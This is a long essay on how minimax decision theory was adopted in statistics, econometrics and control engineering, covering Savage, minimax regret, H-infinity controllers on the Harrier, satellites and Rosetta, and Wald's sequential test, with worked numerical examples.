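The engineer's table from the first section illustrates Savage's point. Action A loses 0 in ordinary conditions and 10 in the fault, while B loses 6 and 7. Suppose the engineer acquires a test for the fault that is right 99% of the time. Using A when the test is clear and B when it signals a fault gives average losses of 0.06 in ordinary conditions and 7.03 in the fault. Using B every day gives 6 and 7. Since 7 is less than 7.03, a strict minimax engineer ignores the test. An engineer who follows minimax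 regret uses it, because the worst regret is 0.06 with the test and 6 with B every day. This objection does not apply to estimation problems, where the two criteria agree, so switching to regret would not have improved the inspector's estimate.

Savage also gave minimax a new defence, as a way for people who disagree to act together. Each member of a group judges a rule by its average risk under his or her own prior. No average can exceed the peak of the risk curve, and a member who is certain of the worst θ expects exactly the peak. If the group includes every possible opinion, the minimax rule therefore minimises the largest risk that any member expects. In the inspection example, nobody would expect a squared error above 0.00207, or a typical error of more than about 4.5 percentage points. Savage thought a group might accept the rule if this maximum was small, though he did not expect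 every group to. In 1956 the statistician Francis Anscombe called this the "only intelligent attempt" to justify minimax that he knew of.

Savage's argument requires the group's members to agree before they see the data. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a member with strong opinions may want to withdraw once the result is in, and they compare this advance commitment to the plans experimenters now register before a trial.

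Savage's programme depended on this defence. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he first proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency acts as if maximising expected utility under a personal probability. He then meant to use minimax to rebuild the standard statistical methods as rules for action. Giocoli finds that Savage partly succeeded with single-number estimates but failed with interval estimates such as "between 3% and 9%", because someone who must act on one value has no action that corresponds to a range.

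In his 1958 lecture *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, Savage described minimax as an attempt to remove almost every judgement except judgements of value, and thought few people would credit it with "more than the formal appearance of success". In 1961 he called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". He replaced it with subjective probability. In a London lecture printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), he argued that the solution to every decision problem is, in principle, to maximise expected income under one's current opinions. He admitted that such opinions are vague and that people may not report them honestly.

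Savage was minimax's best defender, and his move to subjective probability must have hurt the rule. But it cannot be the main reason statisticians did not adopt minimax, because most of them did not adopt subjective probability either. Giocoli describes Bayesian statistics as still a minority approach in 2011, with most statisticians using the traditional tests and intervals that Savage had been unable to justify.

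### Deciding to act and deciding what is true

Many of those who kept the traditional methods objected to using losses of any kind in scientific work. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), Ronald Fisher, the most prominent statistician of the time, blamed "several misapprehensions" for the attempt to treat significance tests as decision procedures in Wald's sense. Harold Hotelling, who had hired Wald at Columbia, led Fisher's school in America. In Savage's paraphrase, Fisher wanted science kept apart from the "sordid business" of markets and planning offices. Giocoli credits the economic approach that Fisher disliked to William Gosset, who published as "Student" and worked for the Guinness brewery.

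Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, illustrates the objection with two cases. In one, a lamp manufacturer regards a batch with 4% defective lamps as good and one with 10% as bad. If it sells a batch whenever a sample of 25 contains fewer than three defective lamps, it will hold back a good batch about 8% of the time and release a bad one about 54% of the time. The manufacturer can put a price on each error and change the sampling rule if bad batches cost too much.

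In Birnbaum's other case, a geneticist rejects the hypothesis that two genes are unlinked and reports that they lie on the same chromosome. Colleagues take "reject" to mean that the evidence is strong, and they also consider whether the statistical model was adequate and whether the conclusion fits other findings. Unlike the manufacturer, who chooses an action, the geneticist decides that a claim is well supported.

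John Tukey had made a similar distinction in a 1955 talk. He said that to make a decision was to "decide to act for the present as if" something were so, and he wanted a separate theory of conclusions alongside decision theory. David Cox added in 1958 that decision theory begins with a list of possible decisions, whereas much of the difficulty in inference is working out which statements are worth making.

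Jerzy Neyman, whose theory of testing Wald had generalised, defended the economic view. His *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) traced the idea of a cost for faulty judgements to Laplace and Gauss, which makes it hard to dismiss as a recent import from commerce. Savage argued in 1958 that science has goals too, so mistakes in pursuing them have costs, "however subtle and abstract". He challenged the critics to describe an inference problem that economic terms could not capture, and to describe it precisely enough for someone to solve.

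The critics never fully met that challenge. Birnbaum offered no exact theory of evidence, and Armstrong and colleagues still say that a theory without either subjective priors or advance guarantees is elusive. But the critics did point out that Wald's formulas cannot be applied without a loss function, and a geneticist cannot say how much harm a false report of linkage does. Control engineers have less of this difficulty, because a controller must send some command at every moment and the resulting errors can be measured.

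Tukey worried that decision theory would try to conquer all of statistics. In *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, Lakens (2022) considers the worry misplaced in hindsight, since most social science statistics textbooks do not discuss decision theory.

### Benchmarks and wavelets

Research statisticians used minimax much more than the textbooks suggest. Brown (2000), in *An Essay on Statistical Decision Theory*, writes that minimax played an essential part in robust estimation, experimental design and the estimation of unknown curves. Brown, himself a decision theorist, acknowledged that many colleagues thought the field was dying or dead. He also conceded that some of its tools, including the general theory that grew out of Wald's 1947 theorem, had proved much less useful than their developers might have expected.

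His main example is the estimation of a curve f, such as the density that describes how often each value of a measurement occurs. Without some limit on how rough the curve may be, no worst-case guarantee is possible, so the statistician assumes a bound such as

∫ (f″(x))² dx ≤ B

A minimax procedure then protects against the most wiggly curve that B allows. If the statistician suspects that the true curve is smooth, perhaps a blend of a few bell curves, the procedure does not use that suspicion and may perform relatively poorly. Brown called this formulation potentially "unhealthily conservative". The inspector's estimate had the same problem, since it protected against defect rates near one half when a much lower rate was likely.

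Statisticians responded by keeping minimax as a standard of comparison while designing methods that adapt to the data. An adaptive estimator is designed to be nearly minimax for many degrees of smoothness at once, so that nobody has to choose B correctly. Statisticians also use the minimax level to measure how much a method could still be improved. David Donoho and colleagues proved in 1990 that, for a broad class of problems, the best linear method has a worst-case risk at most 1.25 times that of the best method of any kind, so switching to a nonlinear method can lower the worst-case risk by at most a fifth.

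Wavelet thresholding, which Donoho and Iain Johnstone developed in the 1990s, is one of the adaptive methods. A wavelet transform converts a noisy signal into coefficients that measure changes at different places and scales. Most real signals have a few large coefficients and many small ones that are mostly noise. The statistician picks a threshold t, sets every coefficient smaller than t to zero, moves the others towards zero by t, and converts the result back into a signal.

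The threshold can come from a formula that Charles Stein had developed for questions about admissibility. If the noise in each of n coefficients has variance 1, and k of them are no larger than t in size, an unbiased estimate of the total squared error is

n − 2k + Σ min(|xᵢ|, t)²

For the four coefficients 1.2, −0.8, 0.5 and 6, the estimated error is 4 with no thresholding. It falls to 3.0 at t = 0.5, 2.17 at t = 0.8 and 1.77 at t = 1.2, then rises to 34.3 at t = 6. The best threshold is 1.2, which turns the coefficients into 0, 0, 0 and 4.8. The calculation uses only the data and the noise level, so the user doesn't need a prior or a bound on roughness.

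Brown's account is good evidence that decision theory shaped this method, because Donoho and Johnstone named a class of their estimators after Stein's formula. Someone can use the software to clean up a signal without knowing that minimax played any part in its design.

### Tests that came before the theory

Hypothesis testing looks like a much bigger success for minimax. Armstrong and colleagues show that the standard way of planning a trial follows from it. If a false positive counts four times as much as a missed effect, limiting the worst risk to 0.05 gives the usual 5% false positive rate and 80% power, because a 20% chance of missing the effect, weighted by a quarter, is a risk of 0.05.

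For normally distributed outcomes, the researcher using the resulting test declares an effect when the treated group does better by more than 1.645 standard errors. The trial must be large enough that the effect of interest is at least about 2.49 standard errors (1.645 + 0.842). To detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, the researcher needs 310 people in each group. The same criterion favours random assignment, because if the researcher fixes in advance who receives the treatment, no test can do better in the worst case than a guess that ignores the data.

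Neyman and Egon Pearson published their theory of testing in 1933, six years before Wald's first paper on decisions. Wald designed his framework to include their tests as a special case. Deriving their tests from it therefore justifies something researchers already did, and is weak evidence that minimax changed their practice.

### Choosing treatments by regret

Charles Manski has argued since 2000 that economists should use Wald's theory to make policy choices instead of stopping at tests and estimates. A test's loss function takes no account of how large a benefit the planner forgoes. Manski prefers to measure regret, the welfare lost by choosing the worse treatment, and to minimise its largest possible value. If the planner treats both kinds of mistake alike, the minimax-regret rule for a trial with two equal groups is to adopt whichever treatment did better on average, however small the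 difference.

With normal outcomes and a known spread, the largest expected regret is about 0.17 standard errors under Manski's rule and 0.84 under a rule that adopts the new treatment only if it passes a 5% test. A trial with 13 people per group, judged by Manski's rule, would have roughly the same largest expected regret as a trial with 310 per group judged by the test. Armstrong and colleagues report that a planner using minimax regret would have to weigh harm from a worse treatment about 102 times as heavily as an equal missed benefit to justify the 5% threshold.

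A drug regulator may nevertheless have good reason to be strict. Aleksey Tetenov, one of Armstrong's co-authors, has modelled a company that knows whether its drug works and decides whether to pay for a trial. If useless drugs pass 5% of the time, the company gains from testing one only when approval is worth more than 20 times the cost of the trial. In this model, a test with a suitably chosen error rate is minimax for the regulator. The case for the simpler rule is strongest when the people who choose which treatments enter trials have no stake in the results.

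There is little evidence that Manski's proposals have changed practice. In *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2020), Manski refers to "a small group" of other econometricians who have contributed. In January 2025, Armstrong and colleagues still treated the 5% and 80% conventions as recommended practice for trials in development economics. Their review mentions no regulator or trial body that has replaced these conventions with a regret criterion, although a review of econometric theory might well miss one.

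Manski's history also suggests that personal contact is not enough to spread a theory. Trygve Haavelmo, who gave econometrics its basis in probability, went hiking with Wald and thanked him in the preface to his 1944 thesis. He also suggested using Wald's framework to choose forecasts. Yet none of the contributors to the field's landmark 1950 volume mentioned statistical decision theory. Manski says the main remaining task is computation, since a planner must evaluate each rule over every state considered possible. That may explain why few people use the theory on complicated models, but it cannot explain why they neglect a rule as simple as adopting the treatment that did better.

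### Savage's theorem in the business schools

Economists did adopt the other half of Savage's book, his theorem about consistent preferences, as their standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Savage had offered the theorem as advice, so that statisticians could check their own decisions for consistency, but economists used it to describe how consumers and firms behave. Giocoli calls this a puzzle, because Savage had not addressed the book to economists and because Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had set out several rival criteria, each with its own axioms, in a well-known 1957 survey.

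He offers two conjectures. One is that economists had spent decades redefining rationality as consistency. They already had axioms for preferences, and Savage supplied the missing ones for beliefs. The other is that the theory spread through American business schools. Robert Schlaifer, a historian assigned to teach statistics at Harvard's business school, found that the standard methods did not help managers decide under uncertainty, and worked out a Bayesian alternative. Raiffa joined him in 1957 and developed the decision tree for their course, which became compulsory for hundreds of students in the mid-1960s. In 1960–61 Raiffa also ran an eleven-month programme, funded by the Ford Foundation, for 40 professors from management schools, including future deans of the Stanford, Harvard and Northwestern business schools.

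Giocoli says the second conjecture still needs checking against curricula and reading lists. Early Bayesian statisticians and the new business schools were concentrated at some of the same universities, including Chicago, Carnegie and Stanford, but this may only be because ambitious universities were hiring in both fields. There is firmer evidence that Raiffa and Schlaifer taught Bayesian methods to many managers than that economists learned the theory from them.

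Unlike Fisher's scientists, the managers had real decisions to make and could state their losses in dollars. The complaint that inference is not decision did not apply to them, yet their teachers still chose expected value over minimax. A manager can usually form a rough probability from experience, and the minimax rule would have required disregarding that experience.

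## H-infinity controllers in aircraft, satellites and launchers

Control engineers were flying an aircraft with an H-infinity controller about four years after the 1989 formulas appeared, while statisticians used minimax mostly as a benchmark. Satellites and a launcher followed over the next decade or so. Specialists designed most of these early controllers. Wider use came after 2010, when engineers got software that applied H-infinity methods to the simple controllers they already preferred.

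### A research Harrier, 1988 to 1993

The Harrier jump jet hovers by swivelling its engine nozzles to point the thrust downwards. As it slows to a hover, the engine takes over from the wings in holding it up, and the aircraft's response to commands changes a great deal. Between 1988 and 1993 the control group at Cambridge University, where Keith Glover worked, designed an H-infinity controller for Britain's defence research agency. Pilots tested it in flight on XW175, a research Harrier the agency used. Hyde (2006), in *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier*, attributes much of the project's success to theory that the group was developing in parallel. The designers worked beside the theorists, so they needed no separate intermediary.

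The group used a version of the method called loop shaping. The engineer picks weights that make the loop's gain high at low frequencies and low at high frequencies. An H-infinity calculation then finds a controller that roughly keeps this shape while tolerating as much model error as possible. The theory did not determine which weights to pick, and Hyde reports that the group learned more about choosing them from working on the Harrier.

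The 1989 theorems apply to a plant whose equations stay fixed, so the group designed several controllers for different flight conditions and switched between them. They used "bumpless transfer", which matches the new controller's output to the old one's at the switch, but pilots flying the simulator could still notice the switches. At about this time, theorists showed how to write the loop-shaping controller in observer form, which runs a copy of the aircraft model and corrects it with each measurement. Each internal number then represents the same physical quantity in every controller, so engineers can vary the gains gradually as the aircraft slows instead of switching controllers.

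The formulas also assume that nozzles and control surfaces can deliver any command, but real ones have limits. If the controller keeps accumulating error while an actuator is at its limit, the aircraft will overshoot when the actuator comes off that limit. The observer form helps here too, because engineers can feed its internal model the command that the actuator actually delivered.

The aircraft's computer was too slow to run the controller much faster than the motions it had to correct, so the group used a version of the theory for controllers that act at separate instants. The Harrier project produced a working component, but only on one research aircraft, and Hyde was still listing open questions thirteen years after the work ended.

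### Satellites with flexible wings

A geostationary telecommunications satellite keeps its body pointed at the Earth while its solar arrays turn once a day to follow the Sun. The arrays are long and light and have very little damping. With a typical damping ratio of 0.001, a force oscillating at a resonant frequency deflects them 500 times as far as a steady force of the same strength. The resonant frequencies also shift as the arrays turn. When thrusters fire to correct the orbit, the controller has to keep the satellite within about 0.1 degrees of its target without shaking the arrays.

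In the early 1990s, European space companies and outside control laboratories began to study H-infinity methods for this problem. Christian Philippe of the European Space Agency (ESA) describes the work in *The Impact of Control Technology* (2014), the IEEE Control Systems Society's collection of successes from control engineering. The companies wanted shorter development times as well as better pointing. With the older methods, skilled engineers had to tune each design repeatedly and largely start again for the next. The companies applied the H-infinity methods through a design tool built on MathWorks' engineering software, MATLAB. The tool combined stability margins, vibration filtering, pointing accuracy and fuel use in one H-infinity problem, although engineers still had to simplify the resulting controller.

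According to Philippe, H-infinity controllers on the Eurostar 3000 and Spacebus 4000 satellites halved the duration of the orbit-correction manoeuvre and saved about 20% of the propellant, compared with PID control and filters. He does not say how much of this gain engineers could have achieved by putting equal effort into retuning the older controllers. A collection of successes also leaves out failed attempts, so it cannot show how often the methods worked.

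SILEX, an optical link between satellites, needed even finer control. Its telescope had to hold a laser beam on a distant receiver while the satellite carrying it vibrated. This was the first industrial use of H-infinity design at Astrium, which later became part of Airbus. The link transmitted its first image in November 2001. Philippe gives the pointing stability as 0.1 microradians, or 4 metres at a distance of 40,000 kilometres.

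The Ariane 5 launcher received an H-infinity controller after a test flight in 2001. Ganet-Schoeller, Desmariaux and Combier (2017), in *Structured Control for Future European Launchers*, report that the method improved performance and reduced development costs. But the engineers had to restrict their design choices to keep the controller small enough to use. Charbonnel (2004), in *H-infinity and LMI attitude control design*, describes the method's use for the rendezvous of a proposed Mars Sample Return mission. That work was part of an early feasibility phase, so it is evidence that engineers used the method in design, but not that the resulting controller flew.

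In 2015, Airbus engineers gave a less enthusiastic account of the same period. They listed several missions with H-infinity controllers, including SILEX and Mars Express, but wrote that the company had used the methods only occasionally, not in daily production. The controllers were too large, shrinking them spoiled their performance, non-specialists found the weights too difficult, and projects often needed results quickly. Engineers often preferred a brute-force search for adequate settings. Since Airbus was one of the method's main industrial users, this account is better evidence about ordinary practice than a list of missions.

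The French space agency, CNES, had a similar experience. Pittet, Mignot and Viaud (2017), in *Attitude and active payload control*, write that when the agency began work on H-infinity control in the 1990s, only control experts could adjust the weights and the software well enough to get suitable results. Newer tools let non-experts use the method in operations, which Pittet and colleagues regard as the definition of successful technology transfer.

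### How structured synthesis works

The newer tools use structured synthesis, in which the engineer fixes the form of the controller and a computer finds the best settings for it. In *The H∞ Control Problem is Solved*, Apkarian and Noll (2017) attribute the limited use of the 1980s theory to its lack of such a method. Their example is an electrical power network model with 90 states, one input and one output. A controller with 90 states has 90² + 90 + 90 + 1 = 8,281 numbers in its matrices, while one with eight states has 81 and a PID controller with a noise filter needs four.

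Pierre Apkarian, of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and Dominikus Noll, a mathematician in Toulouse, published their method in 2006. It works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a form, such as a PID controller with a filter, and lists its adjustable settings.
2. The engineer expresses each requirement as a limit on a weighted gain, and connects the same controller to every plant model it must handle.
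3. The computer looks for settings that make all these loops stable.
4. It finds the model and the frequency at which the weighted gain is highest, and calculates how each setting affects this peak.
5. It changes the settings to lower the peak, and repeats the calculation until no small change helps.

The last step is difficult because the peak can jump from one frequency to another. Suppose the gain is 4 − k at a slow resonance and 1 + k/2 at a fast one, where k is an adjustable setting. The peak is the larger of the two. It is 3 at k = 1, falls to 2 at k = 2 and rises to 2.5 at k = 3. The best setting is k = 2, where the slope of the peak changes from −1 to +0.5 without passing through zero, so a method that searches for a zero slope will not identify it. Apkarian and Noll's algorithm chooses each step by combining straight-line approximations from several earlier trials. If the peak falls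 by much less than these lines predict, the algorithm tries a shorter step.

Engineers lost one guarantee by fixing the controller's form. For full-sized controllers, they can use the 1989 formulas to prove that no controller meets a given target. A structured search finds settings that no small change would improve, but much better settings of the same form may exist. Even if step 3 fails, the task may still be possible. For many practical forms, deciding whether any stabilising settings exist is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can always answer quickly.

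The small-gain theorem still protects against model error if the weighted peak gain is below 1, and the computer can calculate that peak for any controller it finds. Engineers can also run the 1989 formulas first to learn how well a controller of any form could do by the same measure, and then judge how much performance they lose by using the simpler form.

In *Optimization-based control design techniques and tools*, Apkarian and Noll (2019) defend local search by arguing that exhaustive methods fail even on small or medium-sized problems with several strict requirements. They worked with Pascal Gahinet of MathWorks, which released the method in 2010 as a MATLAB function called hinfstruct. A more flexible function, systune, followed in 2012. Other researchers had published HIFOO, a free package for the same kind of problem, in 2006. The MathWorks version had the advantage of belonging to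 a toolbox that control engineers already used.

Airbus engineers compared the older method, mu-synthesis, with the newer structured synthesis on a Eurostar satellite, using more than 1,000 models covering different array positions and uncertain physical constants. Mu-synthesis, which handles several separate errors, produced a controller with 75 states, but the satellite's software could take only eight. When the engineers cut it to eight, the controller lost part of its stability margin and no longer suppressed the vibrations enough. Structured synthesis produced an eight-state controller that met every requirement. The company then added hinfstruct to its development process and used it for three telecommunications satellites and the BepiColombo probe to Mercury.

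Engineers came to rely less on worst-case proofs than on H-infinity design methods. In *Feedback about robust control and analysis*, Pittet (2019) of CNES recommends structured synthesis for designing controllers. To check them, she recommends mathematical robustness analysis only in a project's earliest phases, and Monte Carlo simulation (many runs under randomly varied conditions) later. The analytical methods she had tried took too long or had trouble with flexible structures, and engineers still needed simulation to confirm the problems these methods found. At CNES, then, H-infinity theory became an established design method, but simulation remained the main test of whether a design was safe.

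### Rosetta's weak thruster

Rosetta is the best-known use of hinfstruct. ESA launched the probe on 2 March 2004 to meet the comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko. In 2011, shortly before a planned 31-month hibernation, the probe turned too far off its target during a manoeuvre and went into safe mode. Engineers found that thruster 9 was delivering 7.4% less thrust than expected.

A small loss of thrust mattered because thrusters 9 to 12 push in the same direction from the corners of a rectangle, so any difference in their thrust twists the probe. By 2014 engineers expected about 7 newtons from each, so a loss of 7.4% was about 0.5 newtons. Thruster 9 is 1.16 metres from the rectangle's centre line, so this loss produces a torque of roughly 0.6 newton-metres for as long as the thrusters fire.

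Airbus had also used H-infinity methods for the original controller, but they did not prevent the problem, presumably because the design had not allowed for such a large imbalance. In March 2014, two months after the probe came out of hibernation, Airbus engineers used hinfstruct to find new settings. They optimised the controller for a few models of the probe, tested it on all of them, added the models on which it did worst, and repeated. ESA uploaded the new controllers in May and tried them in a 40-minute manoeuvre. Rosetta reached the comet in August, and its lander touched down on 12 November.

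| Axis | Largest pointing error, old controller | Largest pointing error, new controller |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.40° | 1.22° |
| Y | 3.41° | 0.77° |
| Z | under 0.17° | under 0.17° |

These figures come from a simulation in which thruster 9 loses 7.4% of its thrust for 400 seconds. With the old controller, the error about the Y axis would have set off the fault alarm again. Measurements from the probe also showed an improvement, mainly about that axis.

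Apkarian, Noll and Falcoz make a much stronger claim in *How We Saved the Rosetta Mission*, that the comet manoeuvre would have been impossible without the repair, which in turn would have been impossible without hinfstruct. Apkarian and Noll invented the method. Alexandre Falcoz was an Airbus engineer on the redesign, so the claim has some support from the method's users. But the engineers' own account, published in 2015 with Falcoz as first author, says only that the redesign "contributed to the success of Rosetta's mission".

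The two accounts also differ on points that affect the claim. According to Apkarian and colleagues, Airbus and CNES tried to design new controllers before 2014 but failed because their software was unsuitable. The 2015 account mentions no failed attempts. Apkarian and colleagues say the main obstacle was an onboard limit of eight states (order 8). The 2015 account describes five second-order filters for each axis of Rosetta, which could have up to ten states, and gives order 8 for the Eurostar satellite. Airbus also had an older optimisation program, Neptune, which it still used to refine hinfstruct's results. Neither account reports what Neptune could have achieved alone.

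There is good evidence that engineers used structured synthesis to design a controller that flew, and that this controller worked better than the one it replaced. There is only weak evidence that the mission would have failed without it. The method had been on sale for more than three years when Airbus needed it, and the engineers could change the controller's settings without changing its structure.

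### Ariane 6

Apkarian and Noll wrote in 2019 that ArianeGroup had used hinfstruct to design the controller that steers Ariane 6 through the atmosphere. Their only reference for this is a 2017 paper by Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues, which describes research that ArianeGroup and CNES funded jointly. That paper refers to work on existing launchers and early studies for future ones, but does not name Ariane 6.

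Most of the published results are for an invented launcher that outside researchers can use. Its model has more than 20 uncertain physical constants and three possible payloads, and changes as the rocket burns fuel. The engineers first designed a controller for the moment of greatest aerodynamic pressure. They then worked forwards and backwards through the flight, starting each new search from the neighbouring controller, and interpolated between the resulting controllers. Compared with a full-sized H-infinity controller, the structured one reduced the loads on the rocket by 5 to 15% and the total movement of the nozzle by about 60%.

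The structured controller could beat the full-sized one because it was designed to a different measure. No structured controller can do better by the measure that the full-sized design optimises, but that measure included combinations of inputs and outputs that did not correspond to any requirement. With structured synthesis, the engineers could leave those out and target smaller loads directly. They had also left some room for improvement in the full-sized controller, so part of the gain may reflect the extra tuning. They still worried about repeatability, since a local search may give different answers from different starting points.

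Ariane 6 first launched on 9 July 2024 (ESA, *Ariane 6*, 2024) and made its first commercial flight on 6 March 2025 (ESA, *Ariane 6 takes flight for the second time*, 2025). The launch on 17 December 2025 was its fourth commercial flight (CNES, *Ariane 6 ends the year in style*, 2025), and therefore its fifth overall. These flights do not show how engineers designed the steering. Until ArianeGroup describes the flight controller, the safest conclusion is that the company used structured synthesis as a design method in its research, but that its use in the rocket itself is unconfirmed.

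Researchers have tried to make the method acceptable for another European launcher, Vega. Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues, in *Structured H-Infinity Control Based on Classical Control Parameters*, chose weights for which structured synthesis reproduces the gains Vega used on an actual flight. This gives engineers a familiar starting point, though it does not show that the method improves on existing practice. Choosing the weights still takes a lot of work. Secades, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Mixed-Sensitivity Design Based on Typical Launcher Performance Specifications*, write that published H-infinity designs often depend heavily on manual tuning and repeated attempts.

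### Why airliners kept their PID loops

Airliners use PID controllers whose settings change, a method engineers call gain scheduling. Its well-known drawbacks include long design times and the need to revise the gains when engineers update the aircraft model after flight tests (Dionne, 2022, thesis, Polytechnique Montréal).

The control federation's industry committee gave certification as part of the explanation, and certification is especially awkward for full-sized H-infinity controllers. An engineer can trace a PID gain to a particular response of the aircraft, and can change one loop after a test flight without changing the others. If the engineer changes one weight in a full-sized H-infinity design, every coefficient of the controller may change, and much of the earlier checking may have to be redone.

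Structured synthesis removes part of this obstacle, because a manufacturer can keep the approved controller structure and change only its parameter values. For a similar reason, Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues wanted a method that would work with the software of launchers already in service. Dionne used structured synthesis to tune a predefined aircraft controller without information about the aircraft's mass or centre of gravity. If a manufacturer did the same, the aircraft would still use gain-scheduled loops.

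Research funding and the limits of existing controllers may explain the difference between airliners and spacecraft better than the consequences of failure do. Those consequences cannot be the whole explanation, since nobody could have repaired Rosetta's hardware either. ESA and CNES helped pay for research on H-infinity methods and also bought many of the spacecraft, so they knew the theory when they judged the new controllers. A civil aviation authority has no such stake in a new design method. Satellite engineers also had lightly damped arrays whose frequencies changed during the day, which PID control handled poorly. Airliner manufacturers had controllers that worked, so certification may not have been the deciding obstacle.

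H-infinity methods spread further in a product that needed no safety approval. Yutaka Yamamoto of Kyoto University used them to design an audio filter that restores high frequencies lost in digital recordings. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's collection, 40 million chips with the filter were produced between 2005 and 2012 for devices such as music players and mobile phones. An error in the filter would make music sound worse, and the manufacturer could compare the filter with existing ones by listening.

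The F-35 fighter uses nonlinear dynamic inversion, in which the onboard computer uses a model of the aircraft to work out which control movements will produce the motion the pilot wants. Honeywell and Lockheed Martin developed the method under contracts from NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and first applied it to the experimental X-35 and X-38. The older approach, a gain-scheduled controller based on linear models, required a lot of manual work and did not use the aircraft's full capability. With dynamic inversion, engineers can often adapt the controller to a modified aircraft by updating the onboard model. Fighter manufacturers were therefore willing to replace gain scheduling and get a new kind of controller approved, but the one they chose for the F-35 did not come from H-infinity theory.

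## Sequential tests, Kalman filters, predictive control and collision avoidance

H-infinity control reached a research aircraft about fourteen years after George Zames first presented it. Abraham Wald's sequential test reached wartime factories about two years after a Navy officer asked the question that led to it, and NASA engineers adapted the Kalman filter to lunar navigation little more than a year after its publication. Refineries were already using predictive control when theorists began to prove under what conditions it is stable. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X took about ten years to go from the first research to an industry standard. Sequential tests, the Kalman filter, predictive control and ACAS X do not rely on a minimax rule.

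### The Navy's question

The Statistical Research Group, where Wald worked during the Second World War, began as an attempt to make a mathematical theory of air combat easier to read. Warren Weaver, who ran American research on aiming guns, admired the theory, which was by the British ballistics instructor L. B. C. Cunningham, and kept showing it to officers until they asked him for a version with less difficult mathematics. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a historical paper, Weaver turned to Harold Hotelling at Columbia University in the summer of 1942 to recruit a team. Allen Wallis became its director of research, and Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage were among its members.

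The group first applied Cunningham's theory to the choice between eight .50-calibre guns and four 20-millimetre guns for a fighter attacking a bomber from behind. Some of the quantities were unknown, so the analysts asked experienced officers for ranges that almost certainly contained the true values, and calculated whether the better choice changed within those ranges. The .50-calibre guns were better under four of five assumptions about how vulnerable the aircraft were, and the 20-millimetre guns had a 20% advantage under the fifth. Weaver called the study inconclusive, but it identified the data needed to settle the question.

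Sequential analysis grew out of a question from Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. Tests of new ordnance could take thousands of rounds, but Schuyler told Wallis that an experienced officer could often see much earlier that a design was clearly better or worse than hoped. He wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for when to stop. Factory inspectors were already ending tests early on their own judgement, and the Navy wanted to know whether this was justified.

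An ordinary test does not allow early stopping. If a researcher checks a standard 5% test at five equally spaced points and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Wallis and Friedman suspected that a test designed for early stopping could more than make up for this. They made some progress, decided the mathematics might be beyond them, and took the idea to Wald, knowing they might get little credit for it.

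Wald was unenthusiastic at their first meeting. The next day he phoned to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes this account from Wallis's 1980 memoir, which reproduces a letter he wrote in 1950.

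Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, calls the memoir practically the only source on how the group operated. He also shows how stories about Wald become exaggerated. In a popular story about bombers, Wald persuades the military to armour the engines because aircraft hit there did not return to be counted. His surviving memoranda explain how to estimate the vulnerability of different parts from the damage on returning aircraft, but they give no advice about armour. The published mathematics confirms what Wald invented in the sequential test, but there is less evidence for the test's effect on the war.

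### Three defectives or twenty-seven good items

Suppose an inspector wants to accept lots with 5% defectives and reject lots with 15%, and will tolerate a 5% chance of each mistake. After each item, the inspector calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at a 15% defect rate than at 5%. A defective item multiplies this likelihood ratio by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and a good item multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.895. The inspector rejects the lot when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise takes another item.

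Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions. The running score starts at zero, a defective item adds 1.10, a good item subtracts 0.11, and the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. Three straight defective items bring the score to 3.30, so the inspector rejects the lot. Accepting a lot takes 27 straight good items, because 26 bring the score only to −2.89.

The limit of 19 controls the errors because every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as probable at the 15% rate as at the 5% rate. The total chance of rejecting a good lot is therefore at most a nineteenth of the chance of rejecting a bad one, so it cannot exceed 5.3%. The same argument limits the chance of accepting a bad lot.

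An inspector on a factory floor doesn't need logarithms or probability theory, because a statistician can convert the limits into a table of counts:

| Items inspected | Accept if defectives are at most | Reject if defectives are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Too early to accept | 5 |
| 40 | 1 | 7 |
| 60 | 3 | 8 |

A fixed-sample test needs 93 items to keep both errors at or below 5%, and rejects the lot if nine or more are defective. Wald's approximations put the average length of the sequential test at about 52 items when the true rate is 5% and 38 when it is 15%. The true averages are somewhat higher, because the score usually overshoots a limit before inspection stops. Lots with rates between these two take longest, averaging about 71 items at 9%, and a single inspection could run well past 93.

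In 1948, after the sequential test had already been used during the war, Wald and Wolfowitz published a proof that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average at either of the two specified defect rates. Wald had conjectured this, but inspectors had only needed to know that the error rates held and that the samples were smaller.

The user chooses two tolerable error rates, and the test then keeps the number of observations low. The inspector doesn't have to assign a probability to each kind of lot or treat the supplier as an opponent. Wald had fitted testing into his general theory of decisions by 1939, but Schuyler's question could be answered without that theory.

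### Wartime factories and modern weapons tests

The National Defense Research Committee thought the method useful enough to keep secret from the enemy for a time. According to Casselman, thousands of wartime production facilities used it, "apparently with great success". This figure seems to come from Wallis, who had directed the group. Casselman does not compare costs before and after the method was adopted.

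Factories had to change little to use Wald's test. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig had proposed in 1929 that inspectors take a second sample only when the first was inconclusive, and Walter Bartky extended the idea to many stages in 1943 (the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes both). A plant that already sampled its output could adopt the test by replacing one table of numbers with another.

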